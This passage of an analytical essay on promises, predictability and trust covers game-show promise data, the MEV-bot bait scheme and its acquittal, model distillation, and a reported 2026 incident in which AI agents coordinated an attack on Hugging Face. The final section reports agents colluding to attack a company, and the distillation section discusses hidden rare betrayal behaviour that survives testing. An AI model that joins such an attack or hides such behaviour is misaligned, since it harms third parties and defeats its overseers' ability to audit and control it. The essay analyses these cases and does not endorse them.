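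An explicit promise, which about half the finalists made, was the best single predictor. If the 31-point difference applied to all finalists, roughly 67 per cent of those who promised would have split, compared with 36 per cent of the others. A promise would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, making it stronger evidence than the favourable impression in the illustration based on the laboratory experiments, which had a ratio of 1.3. It is still weak protection for someone with thousands of pounds at stake, because about a third of those who promised would have stolen.

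Finalists made little use of this evidence. Those whose opponents had promised to split were, if anything, less likely to split themselves, by an estimated 8 points, though this just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Finalists' choices also matched only slightly more often than they would by chance. Both finalists split in 31 per cent of episodes, compared with 28 per cent if the same choices were paired at random.

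This is hard to reconcile with laboratory evidence that many people cooperate if they expect their partner to. Perhaps finalists did not believe the promises, or believed them but did not care to reciprocate. Some may have seen a believable promise as an opportunity, since stealing pays only when the other player splits. Nobody asked the finalists what they expected, so their choices alone don't show which explanation is right. The rules also make the choices harder to interpret, because a conditional cooperator who expects the other player to steal has no financial reason to steal in return.

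Promises may have stayed informative because finalists did not respond to them. If a promise does not make the opponent more likely to split, a player who plans to steal gains nothing by making one. If finalists had begun to split more often with opponents who promised, more players who planned to steal would have had a reason to promise, and the difference between the two groups might have shrunk.

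### The wording of a promise

Van den Assem and colleagues counted only explicit, unambiguous statements as promises. They did not count "I came here to split", which describes an earlier intention and leaves the speaker free to have changed her mind. Turmunkh and colleagues (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, examined such differences directly. They sorted statements by whether they were conditional and by whether they were explicit:

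| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "I will split." | "I will split if you will." |
| **Implicit** | "I'm an honest person." | "Honest people have nothing to fear from me." |

(The sentences in the table are invented.) The hypothesis was that people who intend to steal would still prefer not to lie outright, so they choose words they can later interpret as true. As predicted, finalists who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to split than those who made plain promises.

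A careful listener could therefore learn from a speaker's exact words as well as from a friendly tone. She could also ask for a plainer promise, but asking may make the promise less informative. Belot and others, cited by van den Assem and colleagues, found that players on a similar Dutch show were more likely to cooperate if they had volunteered a promise, but that promises prompted by the host did not predict whether players would cooperate. A player who plans to steal and is asked directly has few ways to avoid lying other than an awkward silence.

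Finalists could also judge each other by their earlier lies. In the first two rounds, contestants held some balls that only they could see, and gained by exaggerating their value. About 41 per cent of the eventual finalists misrepresented theirs in the first round and 36 per cent in the second. Their opponents learned of these lies before the final but did not punish them by stealing more often. Van den Assem and colleagues compare the lies to bluffing in poker, which players accept as part of the game. A vote against someone was more personal, and finalists did steal more often when their opponent had voted against them.

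These results are about a single choice, which is poor evidence of a lasting disposition. The show provides one small test of whether the choice reflects such a disposition. In 12 episodes, it brought back players who had split in an earlier final and lost everything to an opponent who stole. Van den Assem and colleagues found no sign that these players behaved differently from other contestants. A steady disposition to split should have made them more cooperative than average, but being robbed may have made them less so, and there were too few of them to separate the two effects.

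The producers also chose contestants for their characters, and everyone knew that friends and employers might be watching. Promising may have led some finalists to split, but others may have promised because they had already decided to split. Getting people to promise would make them more trustworthy only in the first case.

### Baiting a trading bot

Trading programs make far more choices than game-show contestants do, and on Ethereum anyone can inspect the results. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Computers called validators check new transactions and take turns adding them to the ledger in blocks. Some traders run programs, called MEV bots, that scan transactions not yet in a block for ways to profit from them. In a "sandwich" trade, a bot sees a pending purchase of a cryptocurrency, buys some first, and sells it after the other purchase has pushed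 up the price, so it profits from knowing the buyer's next action in advance.

In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from the owners of three such bots. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in May 2024 in *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. Prosecutors alleged that the brothers planned the operation for months, partly by learning how the victims traded, and carried it out in about 12 seconds. According to the indictment, as summarised by Cryptonewz (2024), they set up 16 validators and used bait transactions to work out how the bots behaved.

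DL News' *Court dispatch* describes what followed:

1. When one of their validators had its turn to add a block, the brothers proposed transactions that would attract the bots.
2. The bots bought about $25 million of cryptocurrencies that few people trade, expecting to sell them almost immediately at a profit.
3. The brothers used a flaw in a program called MEV-boost to see the contents of the pending block, which should have stayed hidden.
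4. They replaced their own purchases with sales. The bots' money went to the brothers, and the bots were left with cryptocurrencies that they could not easily resell.

The indictment, as quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*, refers to at least eight transactions that the brothers "knew would cause" the bots to respond. If the allegation about testing is right, each earlier bait transaction worked like one of Angluin's membership queries. The brothers only needed to know how the bots would respond to one kind of tempting transaction, not their source code or the rest of their policies. Anyone could learn that by submitting such a transaction, because the bots made their money by reacting to them.

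A person who kept receiving unusually good offers from strangers might become suspicious, but a bot reacts to such a pattern only if its programmer anticipated it and wrote a rule for it. The bots' owners could have made them less predictable, for instance by having them ignore some opportunities at random, but they would have lost the profit from any genuine opportunity the bots ignored.

Besides predicting the bots' behaviour, the brothers needed to know how to see and rearrange the pending block. The bots' policy was profitable as long as nobody could do this, and the owners had reason to expect that nobody could, because the published specifications of MEV-boost described it as preventing validators from modifying blocks. The case therefore can't show how much damage someone could do by knowing only the bots' policy. It is also unclear how much the brothers learned about that policy from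 bait, because the ledger is public and anybody could have studied the bots' past trades.

The case also doesn't count against the idea that transparency can support cooperation. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, both players receive information about each other and both gain from mutual cooperation. Here, the brothers could predict the bots but not vice versa, and every dollar one side gained came from the other. Making the bots more transparent could only have helped the people trying to exploit them.

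### Whether the bait was a false promise

The criminal case depended on what the brothers had communicated through the bait transactions. When the trial opened in October 2025, the prosecution called the scheme a "high-speed bait-and-switch", while the defence called it a legitimate strategy in a very competitive market (Raymond, *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*). The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. The brothers then asked her to acquit them, arguing that the evidence could not support a conviction.

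At a hearing in 2026, the two sides disagreed about whether proposing a transaction amounts to a promise. According to DL News, prosecutors argued that nearly every step was meant to trick the bots, whose owners had testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen. James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer replied that the bait transactions included no promise about their position in the block, and that neither Ethereum nor MEV-boost had terms of service for the brothers to break.

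Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the victim's decision. Clarke found that the prosecution had not proved one. Sending the bait transactions did not amount to promising the bots a place in any particular group of trades, whatever the traders expected of the system. Ethereum also carried out the transactions less than a minute later.

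Clarke distinguished the scheme from "spoofing", in which a trader on a regulated market places orders that he intends to cancel. Such orders give a false impression of supply or demand, and the market's rules forbid them. Ethereum had no comparable rules binding the brothers. The acquittal settles the criminal charges, but it is not an endorsement of the scheme. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes Clarke as declining to decide whether the brothers' behaviour was "right or moral".

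According to Steptoe, the trial evidence established that the brothers designed transactions to attract the bots, exploited the flaw to see private transactions, and substituted others that cost the traders millions of dollars. The prosecution also claimed that the brothers had learned to predict the bots by using earlier bait, but this remains the prosecution's account because the ruling did not depend on how they had learned.

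The legal argument also bears on how far people can rely on formal signals. The brothers obtained the contents of the block by signing an invalid version of its header, a short summary that identifies it. Prosecutors regarded this as a deception. Clarke concluded that the prosecutors had not shown the signature to be a promise to publish a valid block, since it could equally be a commitment either to propose the block or to pay a penalty, which the brothers did incur. On the second reading, how far others can rely on a signature depends on the size of the penalty, and Frank's costly signals are limited in the same way. Someone who can gain $25 million by signing an invalid header will accept a much smaller penalty.

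### Copying a model from its answers

The brothers needed to predict one kind of response, but a company that wants to reproduce a rival's language model needs a much larger sample of its responses. It can send the model many questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, which engineers call distillation. Developers often use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but their terms of service commonly forbid customers from using it to build competing ones.

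Distillation adjusts a new model's weights until its answers resemble the original's. This uses evidence about the original's policy without producing a readable statement of that policy. The two models need not have any layers in common, and the mechanisms that produce their answers may be quite different.

The copy is likely to pick up whatever appears often in the collected answers, such as a way of setting out a proof, a habit of apologising or a common mistake. It learns much less about situations the questions didn't cover. If the copier asked only about mathematics and programming, the answers would contain few refusals of dangerous requests, so the copy might help with requests the original would refuse.

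A copy is also likely to lose rare behaviour. Suppose the original betrays its user on one input in a million, and a copier sends it 100,000 random questions. The betrayal has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the answers at all, and one example among 100,000 would probably teach the copy little. The copy might still acquire hidden traits through subliminal learning, but that is much less likely when the two models started from different weights, as rival companies' models usually do.

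A customer should therefore not extend her trust in the original to the copy, even if auditors have tested the original thoroughly. Close agreement between the two on ordinary questions would not reassure her much, because the copier trained the copy on those questions.

It is also hard to prove from a model's behaviour that its makers copied another model. The small Phi-3 model, for example, gave replies identifying it as GPT-4. A model may use another's name or characteristic phrases because its makers deliberately collected the other's answers, or because they trained it on web pages where people had posted such answers. The records of the other model's provider are better evidence. If many accounts send similar questions in large numbers, somebody is probably collecting the answers. But outsiders can't usually inspect those records, which also don't show what the customer did with the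 answers. Measuring how much a rival gained would require retraining its model without those answers, which only the rival could do.

### Agents that joined an attack

Copies of the same model might cooperate because each can predict how the others reason. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

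Agents running on the same weights could in principle coordinate without messages if each treated the others as psychological twins that would probably make the same decision.

The agents' messages explain METR's counts more simply than such reasoning does, so the counts are not evidence of it. Agents that can write to one another can propose a plan, divide up the work and report what they have found, as people with very different minds do. Agents with a shared goal also have less reason to betray each other than players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If all of them benefit when one succeeds, their situation is closer to a stag hunt.

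About 500 of the agents exchanged messages without joining. If copies always made the same decision, and these agents were copies in the same situation, then all or none of them should have joined. But their situations may have differed. Two copies with the same policy may well decide differently if they have read different messages or received different tasks. The 500 agents are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the twin argument, but they do not rule out a weaker one.

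The agents' similarity could also have influenced what they did without any of them thinking about it. Agents with the same weights will tend to interpret a message the same way and find the same arguments convincing, so a proposal that persuades one is likely to persuade many. An observer who saw several agents join could use this to predict what the others would do, though each agent would only be responding to what it had read.

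An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. Researchers could give copies of one model a harmless joint task and block their messages. Similarity would be a plausible explanation if the copies still coordinated on a choice that would disadvantage any agent making it alone, and did so more often than equally capable agents built on different models. Researchers could also allow messages but replace half of the agents with another company's model. If the agents cooperated about as much as before, the messages and the common goal would probably be enough to explain it. The agents' written reasoning might also help, for example if one agent predicted another's choice from its own, although such reasoning can be incomplete.
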